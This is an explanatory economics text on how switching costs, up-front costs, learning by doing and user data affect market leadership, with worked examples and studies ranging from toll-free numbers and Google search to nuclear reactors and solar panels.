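*Dynamic Competition with Switching Costs* (Farrell and Shapiro, 1988) models two firms that compete for established and new buyers at the same time. The firm with captive customers typically concentrates on them and leaves the newcomers to its rival. Switching costs alone therefore don't produce dominant positive feedback in this model, because that would require a firm with many captive customers to also win more than its share of newcomers.

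To see why, keep the production cost at 10 and the switching cost at 6. Firm A has 80 captive customers, 20 newcomers are choosing a supplier, and firm B charges 12. If A must charge everyone the same price, it has two options:

- Charge its captive customers 18, the most they will pay before leaving for B, and earn 8 × 80 = 640.
- Charge slightly less than 12, win all 100 buyers and earn just under 2 × 100 = 200.

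The second option also gives A 20 more captive customers for next year. Even if each brings in another 8, that adds only 160, so A earns more by keeping its price high. As a result, A's lead makes it a worse deal for newcomers.

The result depends on A charging everyone the same price. If A could offer newcomers a discount that its captive customers couldn't get, it would compete for newcomers on equal terms, as subscription companies do with special offers for new customers.

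Suppose, then, that newcomers split evenly between the firms, that captive customers never leave their supplier, and that each year a fraction *f* of all customers leave the market and newcomers replace them. Let *x* now be A's share of existing customers. The chance that A makes the next sale is

*p(x)* = (1 − *f*)*x* + *f*/2.

If A has 80% of customers and a fifth of all customers leave each year, that chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 74%. A's lead keeps the chance above 50%, but it is still below 80%, so A's share shrinks. It falls to 60% after five years and 53% after ten. If only 2% of customers leave each year, A still has about 75% after ten years. Switching costs alone therefore produce positive feedback too weak to dominate, however high they are. Even in a market with no newcomers, *p(x)* only equals *x*, so shares stay the same.

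If A also charges more, its share falls faster. The two firms may even alternate as market leader. In *Multi-period Competition with Switching Costs* (1996), buyers remain in the market for a limited time. The firm with more captive customers charges a high price and loses the next group of buyers. It then has few captive customers, so it cuts its price and wins the group after that.

Beggs and Klemperer (1992), in *Multi-Period Competition with Switching Costs*, studied a market with no final period and found that switching costs raise both prices and profits. They also found that switching costs make the market more attractive to a new firm, even though most buyers are already attached to the existing one. The new firm can sell to buyers who are new to the market, and it knows that its rival won't compete hard for them.

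Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs encourage small-scale entry but hinder large-scale entry, because a large entrant must persuade other firms' customers to bear the cost of switching. In *Entry Deterrence in Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (1987), Klemperer showed that an existing firm's large customer base can keep an entrant out by leaving it few buyers to win. He also showed that a small customer base can deter entry, because a firm with little to lose on existing customers responds more aggressively to an entrant.

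*Dynamic Price Competition with Switching Costs* adds that unequal firms become more equal over time, but more slowly when switching costs are high. It concludes that switching costs should concern regulators only in concentrated markets. But firms may become equal too slowly to help a dominant firm's customers much, since in the example above a fall from 80% to 75% took ten years.

### When training helps the leader win newcomers

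Training does more for a leader if newcomers can use skills that other people have paid for. Suppose a new business hires from workers who each know one of two design programs, and a share *x* of them know program A. Retraining a worker costs *T*. The average training cost per worker is *T*(1 − *x*) if the business chooses A and *Tx* if it chooses B, so A saves it

*T*(2*x* − 1).

This has the same form as the network benefit *b*(2*x* − 1) in the smooth model of varied tastes, with the training cost *T* in place of *b*. The market therefore tips if *T* exceeds 2*σ*. If retraining costs $3,000 and *σ* is $1,000, the leader settles at 93% of sales. If the programs are similar enough that more than a third of the training carries over, neither comes to dominate.

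Groove-in is thus strongest for skills that workers can take from job to job, such as typing or using common software. An airline benefits less from a rival's pilot training unless it can hire those pilots.

Even then, the leader may waste its advantage by charging too much. In the earlier example, A charged 18 and B charged 12, so newcomers would choose A only if its larger following were worth more than 6 to them. In Farrell and Shapiro's model, the firm with captive customers leaves newcomers to its rival even when there are network effects or economies of scale. Adding a network effect to switching costs can make a lead grow, but only if the effect outweighs the leader's incentive to raise its price.

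A company can use bundling to extend its lead from one market to the next. Arthur described how Microsoft used cheap upgrades and bundled applications to move its DOS users to Windows, then Windows 95, and then its online service, Microsoft Network. DOS users could keep their old files and programs when they moved to Windows, and a rival system had to overcome that advantage before it could compete on quality. Arthur estimated that a new product often needs to be two or three times better in some respect, such as price, speed or convenience, to displace a locked-in rival.

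Farrell and Klemperer describe a related obstacle, the "shopping cost" of dealing with several suppliers. If a customer prefers to buy email, storage and a calendar from one company, a firm that sells only a better calendar will struggle. Unlike retraining costs, shopping costs affect new customers as much as existing ones, so they can help a leader with a wide range of products win both.

A lead may also let a firm improve its product by learning from its users. Switching costs give it more time to learn, because customers stay while the product is still imperfect.

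### Orange juice, margarine and toll-free numbers

In *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?*, Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2006) questioned economists' long-held expectation that switching costs raise prices. They studied orange juice and margarine, which buyers need no training to use, with data on purchases in a large Midwestern city between 1993 and 1995. The data covered 354 households for orange juice and 444 for margarine.

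Repeat purchases alone don't prove that switching is costly, since some people prefer one brand. The researchers therefore looked at what happened after temporary price cuts. If a household buys a less preferred brand during a price cut and keeps buying it after the price returns to normal, the earlier purchase has probably changed its behaviour. They estimated switching costs at 15% to 60% of the purchase price. The cause could be psychological, or shoppers may not reconsider every brand on each visit.

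The researchers then simulated price competition among firms facing such customers. Switching costs of this size lowered prices, as did costs several times as large. In the published version of *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* (2009), prices were up to 18% lower than without switching costs.

Switching costs give a firm a reason to charge its loyal customers more, but also a reason to keep prices low so that it gains and keeps customers who will be loyal later. If switching costs are moderate and products differ, some customers switch anyway, so a firm that raises its price risks losing future sales, and a rival can win customers with a modest discount. In a simple version of the model, where the product cost 0.5 to make, switching costs raised the average price only when they exceeded 4. At a switching cost of 3, a customer had a 77% chance of staying loyal but still paid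 less than with no switching cost. If firms ignored the future, only the first reason applied, and switching costs always raised prices.

Dubé and colleagues observed the loyalty but predicted the fall in prices, using a model of how far-sighted firms would respond to that loyalty. *Switching Beers?* reports a similar U-shaped relation for beer, in which prices first fall and then rise as switching costs increase.

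A change in the American telephone system provides a more direct test. Until 1 May 1993, businesses with toll-free 800 numbers had to give up their number if they changed provider. From then on, they could keep it. Regulation also required providers to charge new and existing customers the same price, as in the example of firms A and B. Viard (2007), in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?*, examined two types of toll-free service, including contracts with AT&T, and found that portability lowered the prices of both.

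According to Viard, lower switching costs can weaken competition, and are more likely to do so in markets where more of the customers are new, because they give firms less reason to offer newcomers a bargain. Dubé and colleagues cite another study in which telephone prices fell after number portability, and one in which credit card prices were higher where switching costs were higher.

The telephone result fits the U-shaped relation if the original switching cost was high. A business that had printed its number on every catalogue and lorry could lose many calls by changing it, while someone who tries another margarine risks very little. But the rule changed for everyone on the same day, so other events at the time may have contributed to the fall in prices. The lower prices show that AT&T could charge captive customers more, which is what Farrell and Shapiro's model predicts of a firm about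 to lose newcomers. They don't show that AT&T's share would have grown without portability.

### Why people stay with Google

Google handles about 90% of the world's web searches, although its users can switch to another free search engine in less than a minute. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, ran a field experiment to measure how much of Google's share on American desktop computers comes from switching costs, inattention or mistaken beliefs about Bing, its main rival there.

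In spring 2024 the researchers recruited internet users from an online survey panel and asked them to install a browser extension that recorded their searches. They analysed the 1,461 people who kept it for two months, 96% of whom had started with Google. They randomly assigned the Google users to groups, three of which matter most here.

One group had to choose a default search engine and received instructions for setting it. This removed the effort of finding the right menu and forced people to pay attention, but only 1.2% of Google users chose Bing. Among the few people who had started with Bing, 14% chose Google.

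The researchers offered a second group money to use Bing for two weeks. A payment of $1 raised Bing's share of searches to 31%, $10 to 64% and $25 to 74%. Many people therefore had only a weak preference for Google, and some had a very strong one. After the two weeks, everyone chose a search engine again without payment, and 33% of those who had switched kept Bing. In a later survey about why they had stayed, 66% of respondents said Bing was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it.

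The third group could earn $10 by using Bing for two days, and then heard nothing more about changing back. People who accepted made 66% of their searches on Bing after a week and 46% after two months. In the survey, 42% of those who stayed with Bing said they had forgotten to change back or couldn't be bothered, and 38% said they preferred it.

From these differences, Allcott and colleagues estimated that the switching cost was worth less than a cent every two weeks. But about a third of users never reconsidered their search engine, and people who had never used Bing underestimated Bing. Before trying it, the typical user of Google's Chrome browser would have wanted $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks. Afterwards, the figure was $2.99, a small drop but enough to win over many of the people who were almost indifferent.

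The researchers used these estimates to simulate several changes to the market. The last column gives the gain to users in dollars per person per year.

| Simulated change | Google's share | Gain to users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | – |
| Everyone pays attention and can switch without cost | 89.1% | 5.47 |
| Everyone knows how good both search engines are | 79.7% | 0.32 |
| Both of the above | 75.8% | 5.92 |
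| Chrome asks new users to choose a search engine | 87.6% | 0.07 |
| Bing is the default in every browser | 50.1% | −72.93 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users choose | 74.1% | 0.06 |
| Google shares its search and click data with Bing | 88.9% | 0.01 |

Removing switching costs and inattention slightly increases Google's share, because more inattentive Bing users prefer Google than inattentive Google users prefer Bing. Correcting users' beliefs has a much larger effect and lowers Google's share. Google spends about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine on browsers and Android devices. Allcott and colleagues argue that the default on Chrome works mainly by keeping people from trying Bing, since most users would choose Google if asked. A leader that can afford such payments can therefore protect its share even where switching takes almost no effort.

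The experiment can't fully separate learning that Bing is good from getting used to it, though both lead to nearly the same predicted shares. It also left out phones, where changing search engines may be harder. Its participants were people who take paid surveys, and they may respond more strongly to a few dollars than others do.

The simulation of data sharing also tests the claim that Google stays ahead because more searches give it more data, which improves its results. The researchers followed 43,991 search terms that were new to Bing and measured how often users clicked the top result as searches accumulated. Each doubling of searches raised the click rate by about the same small amount. With all of Google's data, Bing's click rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%.

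Users also seem to respond little to better results. The team paid people to use Bing and, for some of them, secretly reversed the order of the results on each page. These users rated Bing lower, but its share afterwards fell by only 3.4 percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance. The true effect could be as large as 9 points. Sharing had only a minor effect even when the researchers assumed the strongest response consistent with their data.

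This part of the study rests on stronger assumptions than the experiment, and the researchers call it more speculative. It covers only the benefit of extra search and click data, not other advantages of size, such as spreading the cost of indexing the web over more searches. Within those limits, the study found very weak positive feedback from data in web search. When the researchers let changes in market share affect the quality of results, the simulated effects on Google's share grew by only about 1%.

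## Producers' up-front costs and learning

The web search study left out a leader's savings from spreading its up-front costs over more sales. Arthur's Windows example illustrates their size. If the first disk costs $50 million and each later one costs $3, the average cost in dollars after *q* million copies is 3 + 50/*q*, or $53 at one million copies, $8 at ten million and $4 at fifty million. Sales beyond fifty million could lower Microsoft's average cost by at most another $1 per copy.

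The advantage of size is therefore large at first and then fades. Suppose two systems with these costs split a market 60:40 and each charges its average cost. Buyers' tastes vary as in the smooth model, with a spread *σ* of $5.

| Total copies sold | Leader's price | Rival's price | Chance that the next buyer chooses the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $19.67 | $28.00 | 84% |
| 10 million | $11.33 | $15.50 | 70% |
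| 20 million | $7.17 | $9.25 | 60% |
| 100 million | $3.83 | $4.25 | 52% |

In a market of fewer than about 20 million copies, the leader's share of new buyers is larger than its current market share, so positive feedback dominates. In a market of 100 million, its lead shrinks and it can coexist with a rival, provided the rival has at least about 3% of the market. Below that, the rival would have to charge $20 or more, and its share would shrink further.

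Real sellers don't have to charge their average cost. Once Microsoft had spent the $50 million, any price above $3 was better than losing a sale. A newcomer that had not yet spent its own $50 million had to consider that Microsoft could cut its price almost to $3.

Drug companies and developers of AI models also pay most of their costs before the first sale, and so do many people who work with information. *The Economics of Increasing Returns* (Heal, 1998) gives the example of a portfolio manager whose research on a security costs the same whether she buys 1,000 units or 100,000.

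### Why large markets can stay concentrated

If up-front costs were fixed, a growing market would attract more and more firms. Sheldon (2008), in *The Biotechnology Sector*, sets out a simple model in which *N* firms sell identical goods and buyers spend a total of *S*. Each firm earns *S/N*² before paying its up-front cost *F*. Firms enter until that profit only just covers *F*, so

*N* = √(*S/F*).

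If *F* is $50 million, a market worth $5 billion has room for ten firms and one worth $20 billion has room for twenty.

Many large markets have only a few firms. The economist John Sutton explained why in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) and *Technology and Market Structure* (1998). Firms choose how much to spend on research or advertising. A better product earns more in a larger market, so firms spend more as the market grows, and a newcomer must match that spending to compete. Sutton called this spending an endogenous sunk cost, meaning that competition determines its size and the firm can't recover it.

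His condition is that the earnings from a large enough improvement must grow in proportion to the size of the market. Suppose a firm can make a product *K* times as good as the best existing one by spending *K*^*β* times as much on quality. Suppose also that, before subtracting this spending, it would earn at least a fraction *a* of the market's total sales, however large the market is. The maker of the best existing product must then have at least *a/K*^*β* of all sales.

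For example, let doubling quality cost four times as much and earn the improver 20% of the market's sales. If the maker of the best product had only 4% of sales, it could have spent at most 4% of the market's sales on quality, since otherwise it would lose money. A rival could double that quality for at most 16% and earn 20%, so somebody would do it. This opportunity disappears only when the maker of the best product has at least 20% ÷ 4 = 5% of sales. The size of the market cancels out, so growth can't push the figure any lower. (The calculation ignores the fixed cost of entry, which becomes negligible in a very large market.)

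Whether quality is this profitable depends partly on what it costs to produce. *Natural Oligopolies* (Shaked and Sutton, 1983) shows that only a limited number of firms can survive if all buyers would rank the products in the same order when each is priced at the cost of making one more unit. The limit depends on buyers' tastes and incomes, and neither a larger market nor lower up-front costs can raise it.

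A good operating system costs no more to copy than a bad one, so if both sold for $3, everyone would take the good one. A better restaurant meal needs more expensive ingredients and more cooks, so some people would still prefer the cheaper meal if restaurants sold both at cost. *Product Quality and Market Size* (Berry and Waldfogel, 2003) compares restaurants with daily newspapers, whose quality depends mostly on fixed costs such as reporting. In larger American cities, restaurants offered a wider range of quality, and each had a small share of the market. Newspapers were better on average in larger cities, but the market didn't split among more of them.

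This is what Sutton's theory predicts, though newspapers differ from restaurants in other ways. For example, advertisers prefer a paper with many readers, which also favours the largest one. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, tested a wider range of markets and found support for most of the predictions. Where up-front costs were fixed, the minimum level of concentration was lower and fell faster as the market grew.

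High research spending doesn't always lead to concentration. A company that doubles its spending on asthma drugs won't win patients from makers of arthritis drugs, so the fraction *a* may be small for the drug industry as a whole. Sheldon argues that concentration should be high only where research is effective and success on one line of research takes customers from the others.

Sheldon suggests that crop biotechnology may fit this pattern. From 1998, six firms accounted for more than 80% of trials of genetically modified crops for release in the United States. American biotechnology companies spent 71% of their sales revenue on research between 1996 and 2000, compared with 10.5% in drugs and medicines. Sheldon considers this account plausible but does not test it, and firms also merged to combine patents on genes with the seed varieties needed to use them.

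Sutton's theory explains why only a few firms survive, but not why one of them gets further ahead. In its simplest version, all the survivors are the same size. The theory also assumes that firms keep their research results to themselves. *Managing Spillovers* (Senyuta and Žigić, 2012) instead lets each firm's product also benefit from a fraction of every rival's improvements. The table applies the paper's equation to a market of unlimited size. The model allows fractional numbers of firms.

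| Share of improvements that leaks | Most firms, if doubling quality costs 4 times as much | Most firms, if doubling quality costs 16 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 7.7 |
| 30% | 4.9 | 28 |
| 40% | 8.7 | No limit |
| 50% | No limit | No limit |

Leaks discourage research, because a firm that improves its own product also improves its rivals'. The limit on the number of firms disappears once the leaking share exceeds 2/(2 + *β*). But firms can limit leaks with secrecy or technical protection. Senyuta and Žigić found that a greater threat of leaks may lead firms to protect themselves, which makes the market concentrated again.

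### Getting cheaper with practice

A producer's costs may also fall because its workers and engineers learn from each unit they make. In *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes* (1936), the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described a regular pattern, now called a learning curve, in which each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost of a unit by the same percentage. If the first unit costs *c*, the *n*th costs

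*c·n*^(−*b*).

For a 20% cut per doubling, *b* is about 0.32. The 1,024th unit, after ten doublings, costs only 11% as much as the first.

A firm with twice its rival's experience then has costs 20% lower, however much the two have produced, but the gap in dollars shrinks as both produce more. If the first unit costs $100, the unit cost is about $18 for a firm that has made 200 units and $23 for a rival that has made 100. After 20,000 and 10,000 units, their costs are about $4.10 and $5.20. If buyers' tastes differ by a fixed number of dollars, learning may outweigh taste early on but not later. In the smooth model, if two firms price at unit cost and learn at this rate, the market tips only while unit cost is more than about 3.1*σ*.

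Michael Spence showed in *The Learning Curve and Competition* (1981) that learning protects early firms best when it is moderately fast. If it is very slow, the leader gains little from its experience, and if it is very fast, newcomers soon catch up.

In *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing* (1994), Luís Cabral and Michael Riordan modelled two firms that compete for one buyer at a time. Winning a sale lowers a firm's future costs, so both firms have reason to cut prices, even below their current unit cost. Cabral and Riordan worked out when the leader is more likely to win the next sale, and when a longer lead raises that chance further. Learning eventually ends, and once both firms have learned all they can, neither has a cost advantage.

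All these results assume that a firm learns only from its own production. If everything it learns reaches its rivals at once, every firm's costs depend on the industry's total output, and the leader gains no advantage. Partial sharing also weakens the feedback. If two firms are near an even split and each learns a fraction *λ* as much from a rival's unit as from its own, the feedback is multiplied by (1 − *λ*)/(1 + *λ*), so it is halved when *λ* is only one third.

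### Memory chips and airliners

Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow (1994) found a ratio close to one third in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*. They studied seven generations of computer memory chips, using quarterly data on individual firms from 1974 to 1992. Costs fell by an average of 20% with each doubling of experience, and a firm learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a chip made by another firm. Firms learned as much from foreign firms as from domestic ones.

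The leaks mattered more than this ratio suggests, because any one firm's rivals together made far more chips than it did. Suppose one firm has made 20% of all chips and another 10%. Without leaks, the first firm's costs would be 20% lower than the second's. If each chip made elsewhere adds a third as much experience as one of a firm's own, the two firms' total experience is in the ratio 46.7 to 40, and the first firm's costs are only about 5% lower.

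In at least five of the seven generations, Irwin and Klenow found no sign that experience with the previous generation helped. A firm that led in one generation therefore had to earn its cost advantage again within a few years. Irwin and Klenow had no direct data on costs and inferred them from prices and sales using a model of how the firms competed, so their estimates of learning depend on that model being right.

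Firms can also lose what they have learned. In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), Lanier Benkard used records of the labour that went into the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, an airliner with 250 built between 1970 and 1984. When production slowed in the mid-1970s, each aircraft began to take more labour, which an ordinary learning curve can't explain. Benkard estimated that the firm lost about 39% of its accumulated experience each year, probably because workers left or moved to other jobs. Some of what they had learned also helped little with a new version of the aircraft.

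At that rate, a firm with steady output can never have more than about two and a half years' worth of production experience. An old lead soon stops mattering, and current sales matter more because the firm that sells most now replaces its lost knowledge fastest. In the model in *Learning-by-Doing, Organizational Forgetting, and Industry Dynamics* (Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues, 2010), forgetting doesn't simply cancel learning. It can also make firms price more aggressively, and can lead to anything from a modest lead to complete dominance.

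### The light-water reactor

A whole technology can also gain from experience, even if no single firm owns it. Arthur called this "learning by using", and Robin Cowan applied the idea to nuclear power in *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990).

Light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel and slow the neutrons, make up more than four-fifths of the world's power reactors. In the 1950s, engineers were also working on reactors that used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, or gas and graphite. Cowan argued that light water won mainly because the US Navy had already developed it for submarines, which needed compact reactors. The first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, went to sea in 1955. When the American government wanted a civilian power station quickly, it turned to the navy's programme, and the light-water plant at Shippingport,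 Pennsylvania, opened in 1957.

In 1963, General Electric agreed to build a light-water nuclear plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price. General Electric and Westinghouse sold about a dozen plants on such terms and lost heavily on them, by some estimates close to $1 billion. American utilities ordered about fifty more reactors in 1966 and 1967, before Oyster Creek had produced any power. By the time rival designs were ready for the market, light water had years of development behind it. France, which had built its own gas-graphite reactors, switched to light water in 1969.

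Cowan also argued that light water was probably inferior, citing engineers and studies that favoured other designs. This part of his argument is much weaker, because nobody built the alternatives in similar numbers under similar conditions. Their record was mixed. Canada's heavy-water reactors ran reliably. But Britain began its first large advanced gas-cooled plant, Dungeness B, in 1965 and got no power from it until 1983. Fort St. Vrain in Colorado, a different type of gas-cooled plant, ran so poorly that its owner closed it in 1989 after ten years.

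*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that inflation-adjusted construction costs nearly tripled between American reactors begun in 1967 and those begun in 1972. Arnulf Grubler (2010) described rising costs in France as "negative learning by doing". Costs did fall in South Korea, and stricter safety rules may have hidden some learning elsewhere. Still, savings from experience can't explain why light water held its lead in America. Utilities' preference for a design that others had already ordered is a better explanation.

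The navy had a sound technical reason for its choice, and the government spent large sums on the result, so the choice was also not a small random event of the kind in Arthur's model. The case is good evidence that a head start can decide which technology an industry adopts, but it gives little support to the claim that the industry chose the wrong one.

### Learning from users' data

A learning curve makes a product cheaper to produce, whereas data from users can make the product itself better. A map app uses data on how fast its users are moving to give better directions, which may attract more users, who supply more data. *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) distinguishes two forms of this learning. In across-user learning, a firm pools data from different customers to improve the product. In within-user learning, it adapts the product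 to each customer based on that customer's own use.

Only learning across users gives newcomers a reason to prefer the leader. When traffic data from one driver improves directions for the next, a larger user base directly helps to win new users. A music app that has learned one listener's taste is better for her but no better for someone who has never used it. Such within-user learning therefore works like a switching cost, which keeps customers but doesn't by itself make a lead grow.

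Even across-user learning helps a leader only until extra data stops improving the product noticeably. Suppose travel times on a road vary by about 5 minutes from trip to trip. An app that estimates the average from 100 trips will typically be off by 30 seconds. With 10,000 trips the error is 3 seconds, and with a million it is 0.3 seconds. No driver will choose an app because its error is 0.3 seconds rather than 3. But on a road with one ten-thousandth of the traffic, the app with a million trips has 100, and the app with 10,000 has one. The benefit of more data can therefore level off for common cases long before it does for rare ones.

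Hagiu and Wright, in *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage*, argue that people usually overestimate the advantage. A smart thermostat, for example, needs only a few days to learn its owner's habits, so a rival can soon match it. Their other conditions for a lasting advantage are that:

- data adds a lot to what the product would be worth without it
- the data stays relevant for a long time
- rivals can't buy or collect similar data elsewhere
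- rivals can't easily copy the improvements
- the firm can put what it learns into the product quickly, while customers are still using it.

Even when data produces a network effect, Hagiu and Wright, in *Data-enabled learning*, expect it to be weaker than an ordinary one and less likely to cause lock-in. Someone who wants to send messages needs other people on the same app, but a user of a map app needs only good directions, which a firm with fewer users might provide with better software or with data it has bought.

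When measured, these returns mostly level off. *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2019) studied Amazon's weekly forecasts of demand for its products. Forecasts for a product improved as its sales history grew, but by less and less. Having data on more products in the same category made almost no difference. The forecasts also improved over time regardless of the amount of data, probably because Amazon's models got better.

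Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker's *Search Engines and Data Retention* (2017) examines changes in how long Bing and Yahoo kept their search records. It found little evidence that shorter retention made results less accurate. This suggests that old data adds little, but it doesn't show how a search engine would do with fewer users, because both continued to receive new searches every day.

Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of the amount of data more directly in *How important are user-generated data for search result quality?* They kept a small search engine's algorithm fixed and varied how much data it could use. With enough data, its results were about as good as Google's, and they fell behind mainly on less popular search terms, consistent with the example of the quiet lane. The web search experiment described earlier found only a small benefit from sharing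 Google's data, but it measured the average effect on clicks, which could hide a larger gain on rare searches.

### Making Google share

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in web search, largely through contracts that made it the default on phones and browsers. He accepted that these contracts gave Google far more data than its rivals had. According to evidence in the case, Google collected as much user data in 13 months as Bing did in 17.5 years. In a sample of 3.7 million different search phrases, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing.

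In September 2025, Mehta decided on remedies. Google must share part of its search index and some data on users' searches and clicks with qualified rivals. It may no longer make exclusive default contracts, but it can still pay to be the default. He refused the government's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser.

Both sides appealed. The government wants the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google asked the court to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reported in October. The two sides jointly requested a hearing as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *Google, DOJ Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, so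 the appeals were still undecided at the start of that month. In the trial court, Google argues that the measures enforcers now want go beyond the remedies order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

If the order survives, it will probably help rivals most with rare searches. Even with better results, they may gain few users while Google remains the default on most devices. Hagiu and Wright also warn that forcing firms to share data can hurt customers. When data gives a firm an advantage, the firm has a reason to attract users with low prices or a better service. If it must hand the data over, it has less reason to compete for those users, and its rivals have less reason to gather data of their own.

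## Resource-based and knowledge-based sectors

Up-front costs, compatibility and training matter far more in software than in farming, and Arthur thought the same difference existed across the whole economy. In 1990 he wrote that agriculture, mining and bulk-goods production were "still for the most part subject to diminishing returns", while knowledge-based industries were "largely subject to increasing returns". His examples of knowledge-based products included computers, drugs, missiles, aircraft, cars, software and fibre optics.

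In 1996 Arthur described two worlds of business. He called bulk products "congealed resources with a little knowledge" and high-tech products the reverse. A bulk producer that expands eventually reaches a limit, such as the supply of raw materials, regional demand or the number of people who like its brand. In strategy+business' *An Interview with W. Brian Arthur*, he described a Canadian plywood maker whose transport costs rise sharply once it starts shipping to California, which leaves room for small local firms. The Wilson Quarterly's *Diminished to Death*, a summary of the 1996 article, gives an example of limited demand, in which Ford eventually has to cut the price of its Taurus to sell more of them. Arthur's 1990 list of knowledge-based sectors included cars, but his 1996 list did not.

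### Arthur's qualifications

Arthur thought the two worlds overlapped. Hewlett-Packard designed its devices in Palo Alto, California, and manufactured them in bulk in places like Corvallis, Oregon. It kept the two operations apart because they needed different management. Conversely, a manufacturer's branding, marketing and logistics belong largely to the knowledge world. A product can also move from one world to the other, as the IBM PC did when it became almost a commodity.

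Arthur called services a hybrid of the two sectors. From day to day, an airline or restaurant processes customers much as a mill processes grain. But travellers choose McDonald's or Motel 6 partly because they know what to expect, so each new branch makes the others better known. A bank with more customers can spread the cost of its headquarters and computers over all of them. Arthur described these increasing returns as mild and expected them to strengthen as software took over more of the work. He also attributed the fall in the number of large American airlines, from 15 in 1981 to about six in 1996, to positive feedback, because an airline in trouble can't feed enough passengers into its routes and so loses even more passengers.

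These qualifications make the claim more realistic but harder to test. If many firms share the market for a high-tech product, Arthur could reply that it has become a commodity. It helps to break his argument into four steps:

1. Scarce inputs raise a resource-based producer's costs as it grows.
2. A knowledge-based producer can reuse what it knows at little extra cost.
3. Knowledge-based products also tend to need compatibility and training, which favour the leader.
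4. These advantages outweigh the differences in buyers' tastes.

### Scarce inputs and shale oil

Technology can, however, improve faster than good land or ore runs out. In *Principles of Economics*, Marshall wrote that improvements could counteract diminishing returns for a time, but not if demand grew without limit. So far they have done so for a long time. American farmers harvested about 25 bushels of corn an acre in the 1930s and now harvest about 180. *Outgrowing Resource Dependence* concludes that technical change has, if anything, been faster in agriculture than in manufacturing.

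Such progress doesn't create a dominant farm, because any farmer can buy the better seed. The same reasoning weakens Arthur's argument, because scarcity is negative feedback between two firms only if it raises the larger firm's costs more. Suppose two companies mine copper for $6,000 a tonne. If one digs deeper and its cost rises to $7,000, its rival gains an advantage. If a higher diesel price adds $500 a tonne to both companies' costs, neither gains. In Arthur's contest between dams and coal plants, a higher coal price hurts coal as a technology but doesn't help one coal company against another.

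Shale drilling combines scarcity with rapid learning. Suppose each doubling of the number of wells cuts the cost of a barrel by 10%, while every further 1,000 wells raise it by 5% because drillers use the best sites first. After *n* wells, the cost is proportional to

*n*^(−0.152) × 1.05^(*n*/1000).

It falls until the company has drilled about 3,100 wells and rises after that. A resource-based company can therefore have increasing returns for years before diminishing returns begin.

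Studies of oil drilling and fracking confirm that companies learn from experience. In *Learning by Drilling* (2011), Ryan Kellogg found that a contractor's rig in Texas improved more than twice as fast if it kept working for the same oil company than if it often changed companies. Thomas Covert's *Experiential and Social Learning in Firms* examines fracking in the Bakken shale of North Dakota, where the state publishes data on every well. Companies slowly got better at choosing how much sand and water to use, but most gave too much weight to results from their own wells relative to those from other companies' wells.

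Both findings suggest that some of the learning stays with the firm that does it. Yet many companies still produce shale oil, even after a wave of mergers. Refiners hardly care whose oil they buy, so *σ*, the spread of tastes in the smooth model, is close to zero. Even a small cost advantage would therefore tip the market if it kept growing with market share. The market hasn't tipped, which suggests that limited drilling sites and shared knowledge together outweigh what each company learns for itself.

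### Reusable knowledge and solar panels

Even after a firm has paid for a design, each copy of the product can be expensive to make. Arthur estimated in 1990 that a new airframe or aircraft engine cost $2 billion to $3 billion to develop and perhaps $50 million to $100 million for each copy. At the midpoints of those ranges, increasing output from 100 copies to 500 cuts the average cost by a fifth, from $100 million to $80 million. With Arthur's figures for Windows, going from one million copies to five million cuts it by three quarters. Both products are on his knowledge-based list, but software gives the leader a much larger proportional saving.

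Knowledge can also leak to rivals, as it did among makers of memory chips. A firm can keep some of its know-how from leaking because it exists only in the skills of experienced staff. But that know-how is also expensive for the firm to reuse, because it has to train new people before it can open a second factory. The knowledge a firm can copy most easily is often easy for its rivals to copy too, unless a patent, copyright or secrecy protects it.

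The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, from about $100 per watt in the mid-1970s to less than $0.40 in 2019, after adjusting for inflation. If each manufacturer had kept what it learned to itself, an early leader should have pulled away, but Sharp, Q-Cells, First Solar, Suntech, Yingli and Trina each led the industry at some point between 2005 and 2015. Q-Cells became insolvent in 2012, and Suntech's main Chinese subsidiary followed in 2013.

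Equipment makers sold similar production lines to anyone who could pay, so a new factory could start with much of what older ones had learned. Buyers also had little reason to choose the most popular panel, because different makers' panels produce the same electricity. Knowledge made solar power as a whole much more competitive but did not secure any one manufacturer's lead. However, it may have favoured China. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2022 that the country had more than 80% of the world's capacity at every stage of making panels. Nearby suppliers and skilled workers probably contributed to that, but so did government support.

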